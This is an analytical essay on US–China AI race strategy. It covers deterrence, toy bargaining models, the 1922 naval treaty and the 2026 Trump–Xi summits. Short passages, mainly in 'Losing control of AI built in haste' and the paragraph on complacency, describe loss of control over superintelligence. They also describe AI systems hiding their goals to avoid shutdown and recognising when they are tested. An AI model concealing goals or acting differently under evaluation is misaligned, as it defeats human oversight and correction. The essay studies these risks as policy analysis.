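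Many critics of MAIM doubt that the leader would get a warning, because MAIM has no clear red line, meaning an act that everybody knows will trigger a response. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrast this with nuclear deterrence, where the trigger is a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that the proposal does not yet meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague lines can deter too. American generals have said they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested exactly how devastating it would have to be.

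That reply may be correct about deterrence, but it does little to reassure a leader that is waiting. A leader that adds some computing power each month may cross the line without ever taking one step that obviously crosses it. Small acts of sabotage can also look like accidents, which makes them easy to overlook. Mueller notes that covert attacks tend to do less damage than open ones, so a government loses less by overlooking them, but they may be the only warning it gets.

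The leader could start the war itself. Burdette and Demelash find that preventive war is more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. In September, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that a former official wanted Washington to consider attacking Chinese data centres. This is one man's proposal, not American policy. But a leader that delays its offer gives such proposals more time to win support, and it has more to protect as its lead grows.

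An early offer could make either side less likely to attack the other. Mueller recommends combining defences and threats with reassurance and rewards, because a state decides whether to attack by comparing war with what it expects from peace. He cites Japan, which started a disastrous war in 1941 when its leaders thought their position was desperate. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also recommends mutual restraint and assurance over threats of attack. A leader that holds back its offer to get better terms therefore goes without one of its best ways to reduce the risk of attack in the meantime.

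### Losing control of AI built in haste

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage should, for that very reason, see a greater danger in losing control of it. A system able to overpower every army would threaten its makers if it escaped their control. It would also have to be far ahead of every other AI system, which probably requires extremely fast progress and so leaves little time to work out how to control each new system. They do not estimate the chance that people will lose control.

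Being ahead does not make a leader safe, whether its lead grows slowly or suddenly. A slow lead would be easier to manage technically, so the leader would run less risk from its own AI than with a sudden one. But it would run more risk from its rival, which would see the lead coming and have years to copy the technology or attack the project.

Tegmark thinks the second danger is so great that nobody can win what he calls a "suicide race". In *The Hopium Wars* he challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He would let countries develop AI tools that meet safety standards, but he would hold back AGI until its makers could give quantitative guarantees, as regulators require for jet engines and nuclear reactors.

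A reader who replied to Tegmark identified the main disagreement. Supporters of the win-first plan tend to think permanent dictatorship is more likely than loss of control, and its critics tend to think the reverse. The reader said Amodei puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 percent, and guessed that he would put the chance of permanent authoritarian rule at 50 to 75 percent if nobody intervened. Someone who held both views could think a great deal of haste is justified.

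In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will build superintelligence, even though it has estimated the danger correctly. To change that decision, someone has to reduce the 20 percent chance, which would be the purpose of a deal with China.

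Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. (Their printed table reverses these last two payoffs, but only this reading produces a dilemma.) A country should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. If racing alone were worth 9, the chance would have to be more than one in two. Katzke and Futerman assume that winning the race alone is worth little, and a leader that is pulling ahead will be the hardest country to persuade of this.

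*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why fear alone may not slow anybody down. It starts with a nuclear standoff, in which a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π,

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the other side, *D* is the damage if it fails and *I* is the upfront cost. If *D* is 100 and *I* is negligible, the prize must exceed 11 when the strike has a 90 percent chance of success, but 900 when it has a 10 percent chance. So a secure arsenal makes waiting the sensible choice, and a country that waits survives. In the AI race, a country that waits gets no such protection. It loses if the other side builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, and it shares the ruin if the other side loses control.

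A leader that worries about its own AI cannot remove the danger by slowing down on its own. In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding accumulating dangers, such as misuse and loss of control, to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. These dangers threaten both sides, so the leader and the rival can both want to reduce them whatever the balance of power.

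Supporters of the win-first plan reply that a large lead leaves time for Aschenbrenner's safety pause, or for moving much of the leader's computing power from capabilities to safety research. Under the assumptions used above for sabotage, a leader that pauses for six months while its rival continues loses a quarter of its share if its lead is 2:1, but only about 6 percent if its lead is 16:1. So the further ahead the leader is, the less a pause has to reduce the danger to be worthwhile.

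This is a good reply to Tegmark, provided the leader pauses. The leader would have to stop in the middle of an intelligence explosion, when each week of progress was worth most, and the plan doesn't require it to. An agreement could give the leader the same six months while giving up less, because the ratio would not fall if the rival paused too.

Not every agreement would reduce the leader's risk of losing control. Aschenbrenner's deal lets American development continue, and a leader that keeps building at the same speed after signing runs the same risk as before. This risk counts against waiting only if signing would reduce it, either because the deal limits both sides' research or because the leader slows down once it no longer fears defeat. In the toy example, however, all risk ends when the leader makes the offer.

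Governments may also fail to see this danger. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They point out that this would make preventive war less likely, because few governments would risk war over something they thought imaginary, but it would also lead governments to underestimate the danger from their own systems.

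Experience may not correct a leader's mistaken belief that waiting is safe. A system with goals of its own would have reason to hide them while people could still switch it off, and frontier models can already often tell when someone is testing them. Rendall and colleagues compare the likely complacency with attitudes to nuclear weapons, since decades without a nuclear war have encouraged people to assume that deterrence will always work. A leader could take each uneventful year as evidence that waiting is safe, while the systems in its laboratories became harder to control.

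### Money, politics and turnover

A government would notice the financial cost of racing much sooner, but the US government pays only a small part of that cost. Private investors pay for most of the chips and data centres because they hope to make a profit. Export controls cost American chipmakers some sales, but a bigger lead brings AI companies more customers and the government more tax revenue, so the Treasury may well profit from waiting.

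Politics could push a president toward a deal or away from one. Delaney thinks American voters care little about gaining a decisive advantage over China and would care a great deal about avoiding a nuclear war. But opponents can call any concession to Beijing weakness. The president who makes the concession faces that accusation immediately, while any disaster caused by waiting may happen under a later president.

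How a change of president affects the timing of the offer depends on what the outgoing president wants. In the toy example with a yearly risk of 1 percent, the leader makes its offer in year 5. A president who leaves office after year 2 and wants the credit will make it in year 2. One who expects mainly criticism will leave it to the next president, who can make the same calculation. The next president might also relax the export controls, so a president who waits past an election relies on the next government to protect the lead. Unlike the danger of war, this risk does not grow with the lead, and the election date is known in advance.

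### How Congress helped to end a naval race

After the First World War, the United States was in a position much like the one the win-first plan is meant to reach. Its economy was larger than Britain's and Japan's combined. Britain still had the bigger fleet, but the United States had 15 battleships and battlecruisers under construction and could have outbuilt any rival that tried to keep up. Each year of building would have improved its position.

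Instead, it offered to stop. On 12 November 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the Washington Naval Conference by proposing that the United States scrap 30 of these large warships, including all 15 of the unfinished ones, on which it had already spent more than $330 million. He then told Britain and Japan which of theirs he wanted them to scrap. The treaty that the powers signed in February 1922 set these ceilings for battleships and battlecruisers:

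| Country | Total tonnage allowed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

It also stopped nearly all new construction of such ships for ten years. The United States accepted equality with Britain and a lead over Japan of less than two to one, although it could have had a larger advantage over both countries by waiting.

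The United States could have had a larger navy if Congress had paid for it. President Warren Harding supported a big navy when he took office, but the country was in a recession and voters were tired of war and taxes. Senator William Borah called for the three main naval powers to negotiate cuts in their building programmes, and in 1921 the Senate unanimously backed his call for a conference. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes was therefore offering to give up ships that the United States might never have finished. In return, Japan accepted a smaller fleet and Britain gave up its alliance with Japan.

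Washington also had an unusually good idea of what Japan would accept, because American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams. These showed that Tokyo would settle for 60 percent of the American tonnage, although it was asking for 70. The United States then made the bargain easier to accept by promising not to build new fortifications in Guam or the Philippines. This limited its ability to use its fleet near Japan, much like the limits Chadefaux's model implies a leader should accept.

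Aschenbrenner's objection to arms control during rapid technological change is partly right about the Washington Naval Treaty. The powers competed in cruisers, which the treaty barely limited, and aircraft carriers later became more important than the battleships it did limit. Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. But the battleship limits had held for more than a decade, and an American fleet that Congress was unwilling to fund would probably not have restrained Japan better.

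The conference shows that a country with a growing advantage can stop and offer terms, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the United States would do so with AI. Congress had to fund battleships, which earned nothing, whereas investors fund AI and expect it to earn a great deal. Navies could also count their rivals' battleships, but AI capabilities are hard to count or even measure, as Rendall and colleagues stress.

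The United States could also give up ships while keeping the steelworks and shipyards to build more, and in 1940 Congress voted to expand the navy by about 70 percent. A lasting limit on AI, by contrast, would have to restrict the chips or research that produce the lead. Falling behind was also less dangerous in 1922. The American government could accept equality with Britain because it did not seriously expect to fight Britain, and no foreign battleship could threaten the United States with sudden and permanent defeat.

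The two cases could become more alike if Washington adopted the proposal for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, because Congress would have to approve much of the spending. Politicians would then have to defend the cost of the win-first plan every year, and they might start asking how large a lead is enough.

### Whether the risk is above one in six

The next table applies some of the risk figures people have used to the toy example. Most are not yearly risks, so the table spreads them evenly over three years, except for Gan's, which covers an 18-month sprint. It also treats every disaster as a total loss, which overstates how bad some of them would be.

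| Estimate | Total risk | Yearly risk | When the leader offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, low end of the range credited to Amodei | 5% | 1.7% | Year 4 |
| Losing control, in the example from *The Manhattan Trap* | 10% | 3.5% | Year 3 |
| China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down, from Delaney's estimates | 17% | 5.9% | Year 2 |
| AI catastrophe, high end of the range credited to Amodei | 25% | 9.1% | Year 2 |
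| Catastrophe in an unrestrained sprint, in Gan's calibration | 75% | 60% | At once |

These figures are guesses and illustrations, and they describe different events, but they show why people who agree that the lead is growing can disagree completely about the offer. Only the last figure is above one in six, but none of the others would justify waiting for more than four years. A leader could also face several of these risks at once. Delaney's risk of escalation and the 10 percent chance of losing control, for example, would together make a yearly risk of about 9 percent.

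The leader's decision depends on the risk it perceives, and the naval case is discouraging on this point. In 1921 the United States was responding to a bill that arrived every year. With AI, the risks of waiting that could exceed one in six are war and loss of control, and they may give no clear sign until it is too late. The costs that politicians see most easily, such as spending and lost exports, are small or fall on somebody else.

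Waiting is safer for the United States if Chinese leaders think superintelligence is a fantasy, because they are then less likely to attack. The same belief among American leaders makes waiting look safer without making it so. If a president announces that America will soon be unbeatable, hoping to hurry Beijing into negotiating, Chinese leaders become more likely to believe it, which raises the risk that they attack before the United States makes an offer.

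## What the United States offered China on AI in 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. The United States was only months ahead throughout, so the meetings give some evidence of how a leading country treats its rival before its lead is decisive. The two governments agreed to discuss risks, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions. They did not agree to limit how fast either country develops AI.

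### Beijing, May

When Trump visited Beijing in May, banks and other companies were rushing to fix serious security flaws in their software that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use such a model to disrupt financial markets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to prevent this, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026).

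Bessent also told the broadcaster CNBC why China was willing to talk. Awesome Capital's *Bessent* (2026), a blog post on the interview, quotes him as saying that the talks were possible "because we are in the lead". He doubted that they would be happening if China were equally far ahead. The Sun Daily's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* (2026) gives his second reason, which was that China, though "substantially behind us", had a very advanced AI industry. By his account, then, the talks depended on China being behind but not too far behind, since the United States would have little need for a protocol with a country whose AI was harmless.

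He offered nothing that would slow American companies, and he did not want to "stifle innovation". He said the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI and "roll those out to the world", which sounds more like exporting American rules than negotiating common ones.

During the May summit, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip. This was a trade decision, but it could have reduced the US lead in AI. Bessent said he knew nothing about the approvals, and Lawder mentions no Chinese promise on AI in return.

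Little seems to have followed at first. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were unsure how much the new channels would achieve. In July, Asia Times (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the two governments were planning the first official AI dialogue of Trump's current term, so the conversations in Beijing evidently did not count as official dialogue.

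### Washington, September

On 12 September, twelve days before Xi arrived at the White House, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Amodei and Altman also wanted Washington to coordinate a slower pace with Beijing. Trump told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The next day he posted that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

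Bessent was more diplomatic, telling Curi and Caputo (2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*) that the United States "remains the leader in AI" and was open to discussing shared risks. Bessent then met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

The summit produced two agreements on AI, according to the White House fact sheet cited by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The governments would hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and open a channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the dialogue also covers today's systems. Some people likened the channel to the Cold War hotline, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree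 to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), analysts saw no major breakthrough but valued the working groups, which could stop disputes from escalating.

Xi said at the White House that AI must always stay under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Trump, who had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", argued for developing AI without restrictions to preserve the American lead. Two days later, as Xi went home, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Asked about working with China, he replied, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." *Al Jazeera* reported the remarks, which ChinaTechNews.com republished as *Trump rejects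 combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

### Shenzhen, November, and Miami, December

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to a report on the speech, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

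On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department moved to protect the US lead by tightening China's access to advanced AI chips. The new restrictions also covered the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but admitted that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. He had also rejected global rules, saying regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

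Bessent reported the most specific result the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters story in AsiaOne, 2026). This broadened a November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

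The fourth meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami, had not taken place by 5 December, when RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported Trump's announcement that Xi would attend. The two leaders have a tariff deal to finish there, and the other members seem unlikely to pay much attention to AI. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who said American officials had already cut down the summit's agenda and saw it mainly as a backdrop for Trump and Xi. Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

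### What the measures cost the leader

| Measure | Where it came up | Cost to the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol against misuse by non-state actors | Beijing | None, and it may restrict China more |
| Regular dialogue on risks and benefits | Washington | None |
| Channel for serious incidents | Washington | None, apart from admitting some failures |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent's speech before Shenzhen | Very little |
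| Human involvement in major military operations | Shenzhen | Little today, possibly more later |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Shenzhen | Unknown without a definition |
| Limits on research, training or computing power | Nowhere | Slower growth, or none |

The protocol against misuse could even help the United States. Criminals can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. American companies mostly sell access to models they run on their own computers. A serious rule against misuse would therefore burden Chinese developers more than American ones. Bessent had told Curi and Caputo that he expected the talks to cover both open-weight and closed models.

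The military agreement comes closest to a concession by the leader. Requiring a human to approve an attack slows the side with the better AI more, at least if speed decides the battle. But the agreement covers only major operations, and both countries may still build whatever systems they like. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition".

With these measures, the two governments addressed dangers that threaten both of them, such as terrorists with a hacking tool or an accident that looks like an attack. The measures aren't the kind of deal that the win-first plans describe, because China accepted no limits on its AI and the United States offered no security guarantees or share of the benefits.

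### Did the lead open the talks or keep them small?

Bessent's claim that the lead made the talks possible is plausible, but it rests on a guess about how China would behave if it were ahead. He also had a political reason to make the claim, because an American official who holds talks with China has to persuade critics at home that he is not acting out of weakness.

The timing doesn't fit Bessent's claim very well. The American lead in models had been steady for years, so it can't by itself explain why the administration started talking in May 2026. The alarm over Mythos explains it better. The plan for a formal dialogue became public in July, when Kimi K3 made the American lead look smallest. Chinese commentators concluded, contrary to Bessent, that Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing.

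Trump's own explanation is more direct evidence that the American lead kept the talks narrow. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that he would "rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot". That remark alone doesn't rule out an agreement, since integrating two AI programmes would go much further than agreeing to limit both. But he also said that people who want to slow AI down were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", and that the country would keep its lead.

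Trump never suggested that he would accept limits once the lead was bigger, so he does not seem to be waiting for better terms. Bessent came slightly closer in his November speech, when he said the need for "new areas of risk management" would grow as the technology advanced. That leaves room for a later offer, but he set no date, and the offer would depend on how dangerous AI becomes rather than on how far ahead the United States is.

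Bessent and Trump could both be right. A growing US lead might make China keener to talk and the United States less willing to discuss anything that would require it to make concessions. If so, a bigger lead would not necessarily produce a better agreement.

The chip sales complicate this. By CFR's estimate, large exports of H200s could reduce the US lead far more than a hotline does, yet the H200 stayed on sale under licence even after the November restrictions. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them, so the actual loss may be small. Still, a president determined to keep all of the lead would not have offered them, so Trump was apparently willing to risk some of it for trade but not for safety rules.

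### Other reasons for the missing limits

One explanation for that difference is ideology. Trump compared fears about AI to climate change, which he calls a hoax, and someone who thinks a danger is imaginary sees nothing to gain by limiting it. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported the dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance". An administration with these views would probably refuse limits even if it were behind. In September Bessent said that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). A government that believes this would race harder if it lost its lead.

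But ideology can't be the whole explanation, because the Biden administration, which was much friendlier to AI regulation and had a similar lead, didn't offer China limits on development either. It held talks with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024, reached the understanding on nuclear weapons and kept tightening chip controls. Both presidents also distrusted China, so the comparison doesn't prove that the lead was responsible.

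Pressure from industry looks like a weaker explanation. Trump said on 29 September that governing AI with Xi would hurt American AI companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. But the heads of several of those companies had just asked for a coordinated slowdown, and the administration flatly refused. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, writes that Trump and his allies dismissed their concerns as overblown or self-serving. Still, chipmakers, data-centre builders and investors may disagree with Amodei and Altman, and may be more persuasive in private. A chief executive who expects the president to refuse also risks little by calling for a slowdown.

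Verification would be a serious obstacle to any limit on training or research, since neither country could easily see what the other was doing in its data centres. But the public accounts of the three summits don't describe negotiators drafting a limit and then dropping it because they couldn't verify it. Trump and Xi didn't even define "minimum". They did agree to keep humans involved in military decisions, which is at least as hard to verify, perhaps because governments will accept an unverifiable promise when they lose little if the other side breaks it. If so, verification might have stopped a stricter agreement later, but it doesn't explain why the talks never got that far.

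Another possibility is that China wasn't asking for limits. On 14 September its foreign ministry answered the chief executives' appeal by warning against "fear-mongering", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The next day the ministry's spokesperson called for stronger safeguards and a global framework with the United Nations as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). The United States rejected global governance, so it did refuse something China wanted, but China could have had a UN framework and still developed AI as fast as before. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reported before the Washington summit that both leaders had rejected a slowdown.

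The biggest problem with treating 2026 as a test of the leader alone is probably that a deal would also have needed a willing China. The American president did not offer to accept limits on AI in exchange for Chinese limits, and there is no public sign that China would have agreed if he had.

### How much one year can show

The three meetings are not separate tests of how the lead affects an offer. The same two presidents attended all of them within seven months, Bessent was in charge of the American side, and the lead in months hardly changed. Testing the lead's effect would require it to grow or shrink substantially while the same people stayed in office.

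In 2026 the United States held talks with China while it had a lead of months. That refutes one simple version of the objection to win-first plans, in which a leader that is pulling ahead refuses to negotiate at all. It also counts against the idea that talks have to wait for a decisive lead. But we can't conclude from the talks whether a real offer will come later. In the toy example, a leader facing a yearly risk of 5 percent makes no offer until year 3, so in its first year it behaves exactly like a leader that will never make one.

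A rough calculation shows how little a year without an offer should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone begins 2026 thinking it equally likely that the United States will never make an offer and that it has a one-in-five chance of making one each year. At the end of the year, the probability of "never" has risen from 50 percent to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 56 percent.

Raising it to 75 percent would take five such years, and a Chinese official who did the same calculation might not want to wait that long.

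## How a rival that is told to wait reads the promise

Waiting hurts the rival more than it hurts the leader. In the toy example, where the leader's advantage doubles every year, the rival's share falls from a third today to a ninth in two years and a seventeenth in three.

Suppose the leader promises today to give the rival a third whenever they make the deal. The table shows what the leader would lose by keeping that promise instead of offering only what the balance of power requires.

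| Year of the deal | Rival's share by the balance of power | What the leader gives up by keeping the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | Nothing |
| 1 | 20% | 13% of the total |
| 2 | 11% | 22% |
| 3 | 6% | 27% |
| 4 | 3% | 30% |

The promise becomes more valuable to the rival each year, but the leader also has more to gain by breaking it. A broken promise would hurt the leader's reputation, though a country ahead by 16 to 1 may not worry much about that.

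### Three kinds of leader who would say "later"

A leader that promises a deal later may be sincere but cautious, for instance because it fears that a near-equal would cheat. It may be stalling, with no intention of ever making an offer. Or it may not know what it will want in three years. A rival can easily overlook this last possibility, because even a president who makes the promise sincerely may leave the decision to a successor.

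Spies could help the rival tell whether the leader is sincere or stalling, much as codebreakers helped the Americans in 1921. But a Chinese agent who read everything in the White House would learn only what the current president intends, which is of little use if the next president decides whether to keep the promise.

The rival can learn from the leader's public behaviour only if a stalling leader would lose more by it than a sincere one would. Most of what the United States did in 2026 fails this test. A cautious government that sincerely wanted a deal later might well hold talks, set up an incident channel and tighten chip controls, but so might one that was playing for time. The following acts would be more informative.

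| What the leader could do now | Why a stalling leader would avoid it |
|---|---|
| Name the measure and the level that will trigger the offer | It could no longer cite whichever measure still fell short |
| Show the rival draft terms | The rival could publish them if the final offer was worse |
| Develop inspection methods together | It would expose its data centres for the sake of a deal it does not want |
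| Accept a small limit on its own AI | It would lose part of the lead it is waiting for |
| Ask the legislature to approve the terms | A later government would have to repeal them in public |

Naming a trigger or showing draft terms would do little to keep the leader from changing its mind. A limit already in force has some value to the rival even if the next president makes no offer, and a vote in Congress would make it harder for that president to abandon the terms quietly.

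The best evidence of whether the leader will keep its promise would be what it does once it passes its own threshold, but by then the rival could do little with that knowledge.

### What the rival can do in the meantime

The rival can race harder. Aschenbrenner doesn't ask China to slow down before the offer arrives, so China could speed up without losing anything he has promised. He doesn't promise a fixed share either, so the terms will presumably depend on how strong China is at the time. China could therefore benefit from racing even if it didn't win. If extra effort held the ratio to 8:1 in year 3 instead of 16:1, its share would rise from 6 percent to 11. Racing makes sense whether or not China believes the promise, unless the extra share isn't worth the effort or racing makes a disaster much more likely.

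Qi Haotian, writing in the Tsinghua University collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), sees the same pressure in military AI. He thinks neither country is willing to appear weak, and that they could "win the race but lose security". In an ordinary security dilemma, both sides would be content to keep what they have. He thinks this situation is worse because each side also hopes to use AI to change the balance in its favour.

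A domestic supply chain protects a rival if the leader breaks its promise to share its AI, or if it shares the AI and later cuts off access. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a Fudan University paper by three research assistants, says that China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies it considers insecure. It cites the conditions on Nvidia's H200 chips. Each approved Chinese customer could reportedly buy up to 75,000, but the American government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips would have to pass through the United States for testing, which made China worry about tampering and hidden backdoors.

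Domestic chips made up more than 41 percent of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025, according to the Fudan analysis. They are weaker than Nvidia's, so relying on them makes China more independent but slows its progress now. That is a sensible trade for a country that expects decades of competition, but a poor one if the race will be over in two years.

Preventive action is the most dangerous response. By Powell's formula, a rival in the toy example that looked one year ahead would prefer war if the war destroyed less than about 12 percent of what is at stake. A rival that looks three years ahead expects a larger decline, so the threshold rises to about 22 percent. It falls to 17 percent if that rival sees an even chance that the leader will keep a promise of one third. A half-believed promise therefore makes an attack somewhat less attractive, which would matter mainly for sabotage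 or a limited strike. But Qi warns that a weaker nuclear power could face a "use it or lose it" dilemma if it doubted that its weapons would survive an attack.

A rival can also court third countries, since the leader in most win-first plans is a coalition. Each country that stays out deprives the coalition of some output, customers and perhaps chipmaking equipment. In August 2026, journalists asked China's foreign ministry about a report that Washington would bar partners that signed an American-backed statement on AI from belonging to "duplicative initiatives". Spokesperson Lin Jian replied that every country has the right to choose its partners, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). Courting other countries takes little effort and helps China whatever Washington intends, but it probably works best before those countries decide that America has won.

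The last response is to accept, as Aschenbrenner predicts a beaten China would. If the ratio is 16 to 1, his reasoning is sound, because any deal worth more than a seventeenth is better for China than carrying on. But he assumes that China will not have done anything drastic before then, and that its leaders "know they won't win". They may think they can still win. The Fudan analysts cite Stanford's figure of a 2.7 percent gap, and think China could be first to put AI to use across its whole economy. An American president could make the offer when victory looked certain, while China's leaders thought they were catching up.

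Lu Chuanying, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, writes that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. They treat AI as infrastructure for the whole economy, while American policy concentrates on the most capable models. A government with that outlook might calmly accept second place in models, and for the same reason might not see why that should force it to negotiate.

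### When the rival also wants to wait

A rival that expects to catch up has its own reason to delay. Suppose that American leaders expect a ratio of 16:1 in three years, while Chinese leaders expect 1:1. The Americans expect 94 percent of everything at stake, and the Chinese expect 50 percent. If both allow for the 14 percent chance of a disaster that ruins everyone, their expected shares fall to 81 and 43 percent, which add up to 124 percent. No division today could give both sides what they expect from waiting, so the leader would not be solely responsible for the lack of a deal.

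China's conduct in 2026 fits this to some extent. After the Shenzhen summit, Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, said that Xi had achieved his goal of "dragging things out", according to the Reuters report *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (AsiaOne, 2026). The analysts Reuters spoke to were discussing the whole US-China relationship, including soybeans, rare earths and Taiwan, so the report contains little about AI in particular. A country may also delay to gain bargaining power without expecting to catch up.

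Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that China has learned to fulfil its side of a promise "step by step" rather than all at once, so that it still has something to withhold if Washington becomes tougher. Under a win-first plan, the leader would not have to deliver anything until the end.

### Official statements on strength and equality

Chinese officials have long objected to other countries making offers from a position of strength. When senior American and Chinese diplomats met in Anchorage in March 2021, Secretary of State Antony Blinken opened by mentioning that he had just met his counterparts in Japan and South Korea, two of America's closest allies, according to the U.S. State Department's *Full transcript of the US China talks* (2021). Yang Jiechi, then China's most senior diplomat, told the Americans that they were in no position to speak to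 China from strength. Xinhua's *China-U.S. high-level strategic dialogue kicks off with contentious opening* (2021) summarised him as saying that the United States was "not qualified to talk to China in a condescending manner".

Wang Yi, who was also in Anchorage as foreign minister, said in a conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations that China does not accept "that any country can dictate to others from a position of strength".

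A win-first offer would deliberately be made from a position of strength, so a Chinese leader who accepted it would have to explain at home why accepting was not a surrender. The United States could make that easier by saying less about its lead, though Bessent and other American officials have their own critics to answer.

Even so, the objection doesn't mean that China would refuse. China went ahead with the AI dialogue after Bessent credited the talks to the American lead. In July, Lin Jian said that China was willing to work with the United States to carry out what the two presidents had agreed, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026).

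Other official statements in 2026 dealt mostly with China's standing. In September, spokesperson Mao Ning answered American accusations of copying by crediting China's progress to self-reliance in science and technology, according to People's Daily Online's *外交部「中国と米国は共にAI大国、協力を強化すべき」* (2026). The headline calls both countries AI powers that should cooperate more. Later that month, a reporter asked whether the new dialogue with Washington meant China was moving towards the American approach to governance. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel and described relations with Washington in terms of "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

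China has its own proposals for global governance. In June, Mao listed the Global AI Governance Initiative, an annual conference in Shanghai and a planned World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. She said that major countries should not own AI and that China wanted an equal and "non-discriminatory" environment for developing it, according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026).

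A country that trails in AI has reason to prefer the United Nations, where every country has one vote. China's influence there would not shrink as America's lead grew. "Non-discriminatory" presumably also means an end to chip controls. The proposals would give China access and equal status without waiting for anyone to win, but they aren't a counteroffer to Aschenbrenner's deal, because China does not offer to limit its own AI in return.

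### What Chinese commentators and scholars make of it

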